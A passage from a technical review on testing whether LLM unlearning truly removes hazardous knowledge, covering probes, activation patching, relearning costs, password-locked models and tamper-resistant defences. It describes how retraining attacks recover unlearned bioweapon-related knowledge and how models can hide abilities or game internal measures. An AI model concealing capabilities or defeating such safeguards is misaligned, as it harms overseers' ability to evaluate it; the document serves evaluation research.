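A probe can score well by learning the task itself, while relying little on what the model has learned. Voita and Titov (2020) demonstrated this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, using the language model ELMo. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word is assigned a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. On activations from the lowest layer, the probe got 96.3% of the random tags right but only 93.7% of the real ones. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that this layer contains more information about random tags than about parts of speech.

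MDL probing replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Voita and Titov's online code is a prequential code in which only the probe learns, with blocks that grow from 0.1% of the labels to half of them. The result is usually given as

compression = n × log₂K ÷ L,

where n is the number of labels, K is the number of possible labels and L is the length of the code in bits. A score of 1 means that the activations saved nothing, and a higher score means that the probe could extract the labels more easily.

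For ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302, giving compressions of 29.5 and 16.9. The probe eventually learned the random tags, but it needed far more examples, and every label it predicted badly along the way added to the code length. Across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, code length always ranked the two tasks correctly, while accuracy ranked them wrongly with eight.

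Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than probe accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, a probe still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The code length was 294 kilobits for the random model and 192 for the trained one. If the random model is the never-taught reference and code length is the recovery cost, the savings ratio is 1 − 192/294, or 35%.

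### Debiasing that made the bias easier to read

Early work used MDL probes to check the removal of biases, not hazardous knowledge. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models learn a shortcut and tend to answer yes if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Debiasing methods train a weaker model that relies on the shortcut, then use its predictions to steer the main model away from the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov produced eight debiased models this way and trained a linear probe to tell from their activations whether the words overlapped.

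As intended, debiasing raised accuracy from 38.9% to between 53% and 75% on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut. But it also raised compression from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9, which means the overlap became easier to read from the activations. Increasing the strength of one debiasing method raised compression further. Better outputs correlated with higher compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26.

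A likely explanation is that a model has to detect the overlap to discount it. Unlearning could have a similar effect, since a model that treats virology questions differently from others must recognise them. A probe for the topic might then score higher after unlearning even if the facts were gone, so a tester should probe for the answers instead.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, added a retraining test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's professions from their biographies, using the original data or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing removed first names and gendered words, while subsampling and oversampling gave each profession equal numbers of men and women. An MDL probe then predicted gender from the activations. Finally, they froze everything except the last classification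 layer and retrained that layer on the original data. In their results, bias is the correlation across professions between the share of women and the gap in how reliably the model recognises women and men who do the job:

| Training data | Compression for gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
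| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked by far the most successful until retraining a single layer undid most of its effect. This was partly predictable from the probe, which showed only slightly lower compression than for the original data. Compression predicted bias only modestly, explaining about 5% of the variation in this measure before retraining and 30% afterwards, and at most 57% for the other measures. It was a better predictor in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, where it explained over 70% of the variation in most of the measures.

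### Information that unlearning can't remove

Orgad and colleagues also probed a RoBERTa with random weights. Compression was 5.61, compared with 4.12 for the model trained on the original biographies. With the random model as the reference, the trained model's savings ratio is −36%, although a random network has learned nothing about gender. The biographies themselves contain words such as "she" and "husband", and the random network preserves them in a form the probe can use.

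This is an example of a general limit on probes. If a network never gives two different questions the same activations, the activations preserve everything in the question. And because each question has one right answer,

I(activations; answer) = I(question; answer) = H(answer),

where H(answer) is the average number of bits needed to state the answer. The equation holds for a model that knows the whole subject, a model that has unlearned it and a model with random weights. A large enough probe with enough training data could read every answer from any of them, by learning the facts itself and using the activations only to identify the question. The total information therefore never falls, and a probe measures how easy the answers are to get at. Compression at least takes account of this, since it charges for what the probe has to learn.

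Deeb and Roger's definition of removal avoids the problem because it treats the answer as something that could have been different, so the question alone doesn't determine it. A tester can approximate this with arbitrary facts, by training the probe on some and testing it on others, as in the held-out relearning test.

When the material is less arbitrary, the tester has to run the same probe on a reference model that was never taught it. *Erased, but Not Gone* probed image classifiers that had unlearned one category. After four of the unlearning methods, the classifiers' own accuracy on that category was almost zero, but a linear probe still recognised 70–83% of its images, compared with 98.2% before unlearning. The probe's success may not mean that removal failed, because *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that a probe also does fairly well on a network that never saw the forgotten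 images. Features learned from cats and horses presumably help to recognise dogs.

### How the choice of probe changes the result

Two linear probes can give different results on the same model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) tested two on WMDP's biology questions. The first predicted the letter of the right answer, for which guessing gives 25% accuracy. It was 67% accurate on the original model and 33% on the RMU model. The second judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and reached 63% and 48%. If guessing also gives 25% for the second probe, the RMU model kept about 19% of the original's lead over guessing as measured by the first probe and 61% as measured by the second. Part of the second figure may come from cues in the options, such as their length.

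In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a probe that generates free text. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output layer on four fifths of the questions the model was meant to forget and tested it on the rest. The probe recovered hazardous content from an RMU model, although earlier linear probes had found little in such models. In an example with news articles, an unlearned model gave the year of a party as 2004, while a probe three layers before its output gave the correct year, 2005.

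A model's activations can provably contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. The output layer gives every token a score, and adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. If the activations encode a fact in a direction that shifts every score equally, the fact doesn't show up in the predictions, but a probe can still read it from the activations.

Their probe is large, though. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations per layer, an output layer has 131 million weights, and they trained it for up to 50 passes. A probe this large can learn a lot by itself, so its scores are hard to interpret without comparing them to those from a model that was never taught the knowledge.

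### Knowledge in the weights that probes miss

Even a very good probe reads only what the model computes for a given input. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested how much this matters with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. Both learned the birth cities of 108 invented people and then unlearned 48 of them. For comparison, Kaleem trained models that never learned those 48 cities, and others that certainly still held them because unlearning had changed only their upper layers.

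Kaleem scored each test by the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten fact looks more present in the model under test than in a model that was never taught it, so 0.5 means no difference. On the models that certainly held the facts, tests of the outputs scored 0.51 to 0.58, while linear probes scored 0.81 to 0.91. Probes can therefore find knowledge that survives in the lower layers.

The probes failed to detect knowledge that remained in Qwen3 after RMU. Their accuracy was 10%, the same as for the never-taught model and close to the 8% expected from guessing among twelve cities. But when Kaleem retrained the model on half of the forgotten people, it recovered the cities of the other half much better than the never-taught model did, with a score of 0.82. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that RMU models recover most of what they had unlearned.

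Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as bad, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Probes gave about 0.54 in Qwen3's later-middle layers, and retraining gave 0.58 to 0.61. With 48 people in each group, chance alone moves this score by about 0.06, so the NPO result is much less certain than the RMU result.

A simple check of the outputs did flag every unlearned model. A model that never learned where someone was born shouldn't give the true city an especially low probability. After RMU, Qwen3 typically gave the true city a probability 2,400 times lower than the never-taught model did, and only a small part of that drop also occurred for people the model had never learned about. This is good evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show how much knowledge is being suppressed.

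Weights can hold a fact that never reaches the activations. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) investigated this by restoring parts of the original model in unlearned 7-billion-parameter models. According to the summary by Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, unlearning left the stored contents intact but changed how strongly the network drew on them. A probe measures the weakened signal, which a little retraining can strengthen again.

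### Splitting information into erased and residual parts

Several newer measures compare the unlearned model's activations directly with those of the original. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* starts from the information that the original model's activations, B, contain about whether a text belongs to the forget set, Y:

I(Y; B) = erased information + residual information.

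The residual part is also present in the unlearned model's activations, but the erased part isn't. To estimate the residual, the paper trains a linear probe on each model and pushes the two probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes can predict Y while agreeing, the more information about Y the models share. Since Y is either yes or no, the models can share at most 1 bit.

On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual information after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, so the measure meets the requirement that a model never taught the material should show almost none. Across three families of models, residual information correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether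 a text was in the training data.

The estimates are not fully consistent, however. The original model is the same in every comparison, so the erased and residual parts should always have the same sum, but the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. That spread is as large as many of the differences between methods. The estimate of the residual is also a lower bound, so although a high value is cause for concern, a low one doesn't prove removal. The estimates also measure whether a model recognises a forgotten text, which is different from whether it knows the answers in it.

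### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues do without a trained probe. They use activation patching, which copies one model's activations into another at a chosen layer and lets the second model finish the computation. The receiving model is always the original, because it knows how to turn the right activations into the answer. They measure

- D₁, the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when the activations come from a never-taught model, and
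- D₂, the same fall when they come from the unlearned model.

D₂ should be about as large as D₁ if unlearning erased the fact at that layer, and near zero if the fact is intact. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) is the average of D₂ ÷ D₁ over the layers where D₁ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger D₁. Each ratio is limited to between 0 and 1 before averaging. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is erased.

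In one example, patching detected knowledge that the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to earlier activations, largely missed. A model trained to say "I don't know" had supposedly unlearned that an author writes historical fiction. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, but the UDS was only 0.21. At layer 13, patching in activations from the never-taught model lowered the log-probability by 1.30, while patching in those from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.30. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations so that the output layer couldn't decode the fact directly, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

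The score also rises with the amount removed, which few measures of remaining knowledge have been shown to do. Lee and colleagues applied it to 1-billion-parameter models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set, and the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. In a test on 60 models, half of them trained on the forgotten material, its accuracy in distinguishing the two groups was rated 0.971, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens.

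The receiving model may supply the missing fact itself, an objection that *TULIP* (2026) raises against earlier patching experiments. Here the original model still has access to the question through unreplaced activations. Dividing by D₁ corrects for much of this, since the original model can compensate in the same way when given the never-taught model's activations. Because the score is capped at 1, a badly damaged model gets the same score as one from which the fact has been cleanly removed. Lee and colleagues tested the score only on TOFU. They showed that it stays fairly stable through one pass of retraining, but didn't measure how well it predicts the number of steps a model needs to recover.

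### J-Access and the steps needed to recover

*Measure, Don't Optimize* does test prediction. Its score, J-Access, counts how often a forgotten name turns up inside a model that doesn't output it. The researchers take activations from the middle and later layers and use a linear approximation of the rest of the network to estimate which tokens they would lead to. If part of the name is among the top ten, it counts as accessible. They then compare the share of accessible names, A, with two other models:

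J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never-taught) ÷ (A_original − A_never-taught).

Across 398 models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods, the median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the never-taught model. The scores agreed fairly well with the UDS (the correlation was −0.72, negative because a higher UDS means more erasure).

The researchers then retrained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with more accessible names recovered sooner. J-Access had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed to bring the average probability of the held-out answers back to half its original level, so it accounts for about half the variation in the order of recovery. It predicted the number of answers that came back less well, with a correlation of 0.35. Among models whose outputs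 had passed the forgetting test, where a developer most needs a warning, that correlation fell to 0.18.

The three measures give conflicting impressions of the same unlearning methods:

| Method | Residual information (bits) | UDS (1 = erased) | Median J-Access (0 = never-taught level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
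| RMU | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

RMU scores best on residual information and worst on J-Access. Some of the conflict comes from differences in models and settings, since the UDS figures are for one selected model per method and the J-Access figures are medians over many. Results also vary widely within a method. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, an RMU model with a UDS of 0.99 recovered none of its held-out answers, while another with a UDS of 0.17 recovered about 70%. The method is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model has kept. All these figures are for facts that the models learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

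### Why not to train on the score

A developer might reasonably try to lower J-Access during unlearning, since models with low scores tend to recover more slowly. The same researchers tried this by adding a penalty on the score to the unlearning objective, with three random seeds at each strength:

| Strength of penalty | J-Access | UDS | Share of held-out answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
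| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

J-Access fell, but the UDS hardly changed and retraining brought back more answers than before. The penalty made the names harder for J-Access to detect but didn't remove the knowledge that retraining restores. J-Access therefore fails the requirement that a developer can't game the measure. The researchers advise keeping internal scores as independent checks, and using one as a training target only after showing that lower scores correspond to deeper erasure and less recovery.

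Although training against probes can backfire, it sometimes makes unlearned information harder to recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed an unlearning method, PARS, that penalises whatever a set of probes can extract and refits the probes as the model changes. On news articles, verbatim recall after a short relearning attack was 26.8 out of 100, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist such attacks. Refitting may explain the improvement, because the model can't avoid the penalty by moving the information to where an old probe can't detect it. The benefit was smaller for questions about the articles' content, where PARS scored 45.3 and SAM 50.1. On TOFU, the PARS model had the same score after relearning as one unlearned with NPO.

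## Cases where cost and knowledge come apart

A developer who trains a model against a measure of hidden knowledge can't tell from a better score whether the knowledge is gone. To test whether a measure tracks knowledge, researchers need models whose contents they already know. If two models hold the same knowledge but recovering it from one takes far more effort, the difference must come from something else.

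### Unlocking a known ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Giving the password shows that the model still has the ability. The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password. They tested pretrained models on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

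For the three tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovery should take this few examples when the ability is fully intact. MMLU took a few hundred, even though that ability was intact too. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a long one and easier to memorise. Counting examples probably exaggerates the difference, because three hundred four-option answers hold at most 600 bits, and a single computer program could easily hold as much.

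Poor training examples also made the measured cost too high. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model's performance above Llama-7B's own, but often left it far below the hidden level, and adding more examples didn't help. Performance at explaining mistakes in code levelled off too low even with one set of good examples, but not with examples from the model that the locked model had learned to imitate. A tester who required full recovery and had only the first set would have recorded an unlimited cost.

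Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability without any good examples. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model then rarely found a correct solution to reward.

The amount of data needed to recover a hidden ability also depended on how the researchers hid it. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, models trained from scratch in the locked state needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training. A difference of that size between two unlearning methods may therefore not reflect a difference in how much knowledge each one left.

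A few examples from the weak model slightly improved the locked model's performance on two of the four tasks. Those examples were no better than the answers the locked model already gave, so they are unlikely to have taught it the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues treat the effect as a flaw in their locks, but a tester could use it as a sign that a model has a hidden ability.

Password-locked models are an easy case. The researchers had trained most of them to do the task well when given the password, which probably made the ability easier to bring out. They also did not try to build locks that resist training.

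### Counting what a model was taught

A password shows that an ability is present, but not how much knowledge lies behind it. With invented facts, researchers can count the bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, choosing each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person's details hold log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits. Leaving out the names, the amount a model has learned about N people is

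bits learned = N × (47.6 − the model's loss on one person's details, in bits).

If the loss is 7.6 bits per person, a model trained on 10,000 people has learned about 400,000 bits. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

Real text is harder to count, because a model can predict some of it without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by using a second model as a reference:

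memorised bits = bits needed with the reference − bits needed with the better of the two models.

If a passage takes 30 bits to encode with the reference model and 12 with the model under test, the tested model has memorised 18 bits of it. An arithmetic problem that both models can work out adds nothing to this count. On random strings, which have no pattern to work out, GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

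Such models could serve as a calibration set for recovery costs. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that early unlearning benchmarks used books and facts that models had already met in pretraining, so researchers had little control over each model's exposure to them. With a set of 10,000 invented people, a tester could train matched models on none, a quarter, half and all of the set, a range of zero to 476,000 bits. The tester could then hide the facts in each model and check whether recovery cost falls steadily as the number of stored bits rises. Nobody seems to have published a curve of recovery cost against stored bits.

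The tester would have to count the bits before hiding the facts, because both methods calculate the bits from the probabilities a model gives to the right answers. A model that still stores the facts but suppresses the answers would appear to have stored nothing.

Stored facts can be hard to reach even when nobody has hidden them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on only one fixed version of each biography, and these stored almost as many bits as models trained on varied wording. But they cite earlier experiments in which models trained on such uniform text could memorise it word for word, yet could use almost none of the knowledge for other tasks. A relearning test that used only questions and answers might make these models appear to hold almost nothing. Testing with the original wording as well would detect the stored facts.

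### Making retraining fail

A developer can also leave the knowledge alone and interfere with the retraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result about how many steps training needs. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only the slope of the loss is guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss after about

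steps = √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε) − 1,

where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Making the loss 10,000 times as steeply curved therefore multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 100.

The SpecDef method greatly enlarges the strongest directions in a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model's answers stay practically the same, but training steps of ordinary size are now far too large and ruin the model. Steps small enough to avoid this damage have no effect, because computers store the weights with limited precision.

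Because SpecDef leaves the model's answers unchanged, it can't have removed any knowledge. Scores on WMDP and MMLU moved by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The researchers applied SpecDef to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. Before that, the copy could relearn enough in 20 steps to score over 60% on WMDP's biology questions. After SpecDef enlarged the strongest directions 10,000 times, the copy broke down at all five learning rates tested.

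A model treated with SpecDef still contains the knowledge intact, as encrypted weights do, and the cost of recovering it by ordinary training is enormous. But the treated model still runs normally, so prompts should work on it exactly as they did before.

Earlier defences tried to do something similar through training. Tamper attack resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first makes a model unlearn the material. It then simulates retraining attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The paper reports that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining in tests against 28 attacks.

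Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks on the published model. The developers had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the biology score only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each raised the score to over 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. Recovery was more reliable when they used standard training software and made modest changes to the settings.

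The researchers also found that in some of the failed attacks, the gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, became extremely large in the first few training steps. They suspect that this damaged the model before it could relearn anything. If so, much of TAR's apparent resistance came from unstable training rather than missing knowledge.

Results for another defence, RepNoise, also depended heavily on chance. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced it, reports that at the same learning rate, the defence withstood three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another seed.

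*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how differences between seeds can make a comparison misleading. With the first seed, a model protected by RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 after retraining, against 27.5 for a newer method called BECON, so RepNoise looked better. With the other two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times. These scores measure harmful responses, not knowledge, but a relearning test based on a single run could be misleading for the same reason.

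### How far a wider search helps

An obvious answer to defences like these is to try many ways of retraining and report only the cheapest. Rosati and colleagues did this with five learning rates, training each model until it scored over 60% on WMDP's biology questions:

| Model | Score before retraining | Steps at the lowest learning rate tried | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not unlearned | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
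| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached in 510 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached in 510 | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | broke down | broke down at every rate |
| Strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 40.8% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

(The filtered model is a different kind of model, and the researchers tested it only at the two highest rates.)

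For every defence except SpecDef, the search removed most of the apparent resistance. The number of steps needed to recover the RMU model fell from over 510 to 23, and for the TAR model it fell from over 510 to 66. TAR still took about three times as many steps as RMU, but far fewer than the 5,000 its developers had reported.

SpecDef is a harder test. The researchers also tried three optimisers that take the curvature of the loss into account. One, Muon, sometimes got a model past 60% when the enlargement was moderate, but not when it was large. But they prove that someone who knows how such defences work can restore fast training at a cost that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The same model can therefore be almost impossible or fairly easy to retrain, depending on the tester.

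Trying more recovery methods corrects the estimated recovery cost only if one of them works. If none does, the tester can't tell whether a working method exists. The developer could help by giving the tester a record of every change made to the weights after pretraining. The tester should also try methods other than training, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost.

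### Broken models

A model can also be hard to retrain because unlearning has ruined it. Rosati and colleagues, following earlier work on "self-destructing" models, count a model's collapse under retraining as a success for the defender. That makes sense if the aim is to stop misuse, but the collapse doesn't show whether the model still had the knowledge.

The TRIAGE study, which gave every model the same small amount of retraining, shows how to recognise models that were already broken. It measures how sensitive the loss on a set of texts is to each weight, before and after unlearning:

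shift = size of the change in the sensitivities ÷ size of the original sensitivities.

The sensitivity of a weight is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to it. A large shift on hazardous text suggests that unlearning did something to the subject, while a large shift on ordinary Wikipedia text suggests that it damaged the whole model. Eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell into three groups:

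| What unlearning did | Methods | Shift on ordinary text | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed the subject, spared the rest | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Damaged the whole model | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11–15% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

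The first and last groups both regained almost nothing, but that isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed. The models in the first group had hardly forgotten anything, so they had little to regain. Those in the last group could no longer answer questions of any kind much better than chance. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to about 1,000 times its previous level. A tester who looked only at the accuracy regained would have ranked these six models as the most thoroughly unlearned.

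A tester may be able to find the broken models without the sensitivity measure, because their scores on general questions had collapsed too. The measure also doesn't show what happened to the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* notes that a shift may come from removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows. If a model has collapsed, its relearning test is inconclusive.

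Damage also helps explain TAR's results. Qi and colleagues found that the updated TAR model's score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and that it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" An earlier version's low score on WMDP's biology questions partly reflected their format. It seemed to guess at random in the standard format, but got over 45% right when the researchers used the model's usual chat format.

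Even a model that seems broken may still hold most of what it learned. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) used the invented biographies to study models whose main weights could take only three values. Partway through training, the number of bits these models appeared to store often fell sharply. The researchers then trained three of the collapsed models further at a safe learning rate, showing them each fact 250 times. They reached only 0.13 to 0.16 bits per parameter, while a new model that had never been taught the facts reached 0.27 with the same amount of training.

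But when the researchers measured the loss on each part of the biographies separately in 11 collapsed models, the whole increase was on the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. The models predicted names, universities and other details about as well as before. The formula adds up the losses on all the details, so a confident wrong prediction of the month can cancel the credit for predicting the university correctly. A tester can avoid this by counting the bits for each kind of fact separately and treating negative values as zero.

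### Fast learners with little stored

The measure can also overstate residual knowledge. A capable model may need very little training to learn a subject it was never taught, so needing little training doesn't prove that it already had the knowledge.

Comparing each model with a never-taught reference of equal ability should correct this. Suppose a slow learner needs 200 steps to relearn a subject after unlearning, while its never-taught reference needs 2,000. A faster learner that was never taught the subject also needs 200 steps. The savings ratio is 90% for the first model but zero for the second, because the second model's reference also needs 200.

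The savings ratio depends heavily on the reference cost, as the filtered model in the table above shows. That model passed 60% after 126 steps, but in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models still resisted recovery after about 10,000. With 126 steps as the reference cost, TAR's savings ratio is 48%, which suggests that TAR removed about half of the advantage of prior learning. With 10,000 steps, the ratio is over 99%. Neither figure is reliable, because the two experiments weren't designed to be combined and the TAR and filtered models differ in more than what they were taught.

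It isn't clear why the filtered model learned so quickly in the later test. It started at 40.8%, closer to the target than any of the unlearned models. Its unfiltered counterpart originally scored only 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions. If the two scores are comparable, the filtered model surpassed its counterpart after retraining, so it must have learned something new, either biology or a better way of choosing between the options. At a third of that learning rate, the filtered model reached only 47.6% in 510 steps.

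There is a further difficulty with fast learners, even when the reference is a perfect match. Llama-3.1-8B needed ten steps to pass 60% although nobody had made it unlearn anything. Suppose a very capable never-taught reference needs only 30. A model that had kept all its knowledge would then have a savings ratio of 67%, when it should be 100%. The tester can correct this by also measuring the original model:

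share kept = (reference cost − unlearned cost) ÷ (reference cost − original cost).

The share is 100% if the unlearned model needs ten steps, like the original, and 50% if it needs 20. But the scale is now only 20 steps long, and the step counts in the table above often varied by five or more between runs. A good reference removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision, so step counts become less informative as models learn faster.

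Counting bits avoids the problem for arbitrary facts, because even the fastest learner has to get them from its training data. It does not avoid the problem for skills or for facts that a model can work out from general knowledge.

### When the cost becomes the target

All these errors become more likely when a developer tries to raise the recovery cost itself. The methods most likely to succeed raise it for the kinds of retraining the developer has in mind. TAR resisted some of the attacks its developers tried, but resisted slightly different ones much less well. Tran and Woo's method for delaying relearning slowed it in image classifiers but not in an image generator retrained with a different optimiser. Penalising J-Access lowered the J-Access score, but retraining then recovered more answers than before.

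Choosing a never-taught model as the target doesn't solve this problem. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* examined unlearned models that closely matched a retrained reference on the wordings used during unlearning. On paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, which means they gave the right answer about 17 times the probability. Methods that worked by changing the loss had mostly suppressed particular wordings. Tests on new paraphrases showed that 77–87% of the models produced by these methods had kept the facts.

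A high recovery cost is weaker evidence of removal if the developer was aiming for a high cost. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a developer removed the knowledge or only hid it. The tester retrains the model for 1,000 steps, and the model passes if the knowledge doesn't return. Assume a model without the knowledge would always pass. If only 5% of models with hidden knowledge would also pass, a pass raises the probability of removal from 50% to 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%. If the developer has trained the model to resist retraining, perhaps 80% of models with hidden knowledge would pass, and a pass raises the probability only to 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56%.

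The slow relearning of filtered models is fairly convincing partly because O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to resist an attack. If a developer has trained a model to resist attacks, the tester should choose the retraining methods independently, after the developer has fixed the weights, and include some that the developer has never seen. If the cost is high for the methods used in development and low for the others, the developer has probably made the knowledge harder to recover by those methods without removing it.

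## What a recovery cost says about risk

If a developer makes knowledge harder to recover without removing it, an attacker still has to do the extra work to recover it. The recovery cost may therefore be worth reporting as a measure of security, even when it fails as a measure of how much knowledge remains.

### Paying for the cheapest route

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) largely take this view in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, they conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". On this view, it doesn't matter whether 1,000 steps of retraining elicit old knowledge or teach new knowledge, and the tester doesn't need a reference model that was never taught the knowledge. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for attacks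 on language models. It counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate, so that developers can compare models at equal attacker compute.

The objection is that attackers choose the cheapest route, which may not be the one the tester measured:

cost to the attacker = the lowest of the costs of retraining the model, altering or prompting it in some other way, using a different model, and finding the information elsewhere.

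A measured retraining cost is an upper limit on the protection a safeguard gives. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers often undo defences with far less retraining than the developers reported, as happened with TAR. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, but people can also prune a model, merge it with another or store its weights at lower precision. Researchers have not yet tested these methods systematically against tamper-resistant models.

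A high recovery cost adds less security when an attacker can get the same knowledge from a different model for less. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which studies a defence against harmful fine-tuning, concedes that protecting a released model matters less if the attacker can afford to train or adapt another one. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours to pretrain each of their models, or roughly $47,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Raising the recovery cost above that would add little security against someone able to repeat the pretraining. An attacker who can download a comparable model that already has the knowledge pays almost nothing.

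Only one attacker also has to pay the recovery cost for others to benefit. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide attackers into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A group in the upper tiers can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A recovery cost of $100,000 would put off nearly every individual, but it protects nobody once a single group has paid it and shared the weights. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest attacker likely to share the weights.

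### Ten thousand steps in chip-hours

The retraining that the filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance* sounds like a lot, but it cost very little. With the budget rounded to 300 million tokens,

operations = 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

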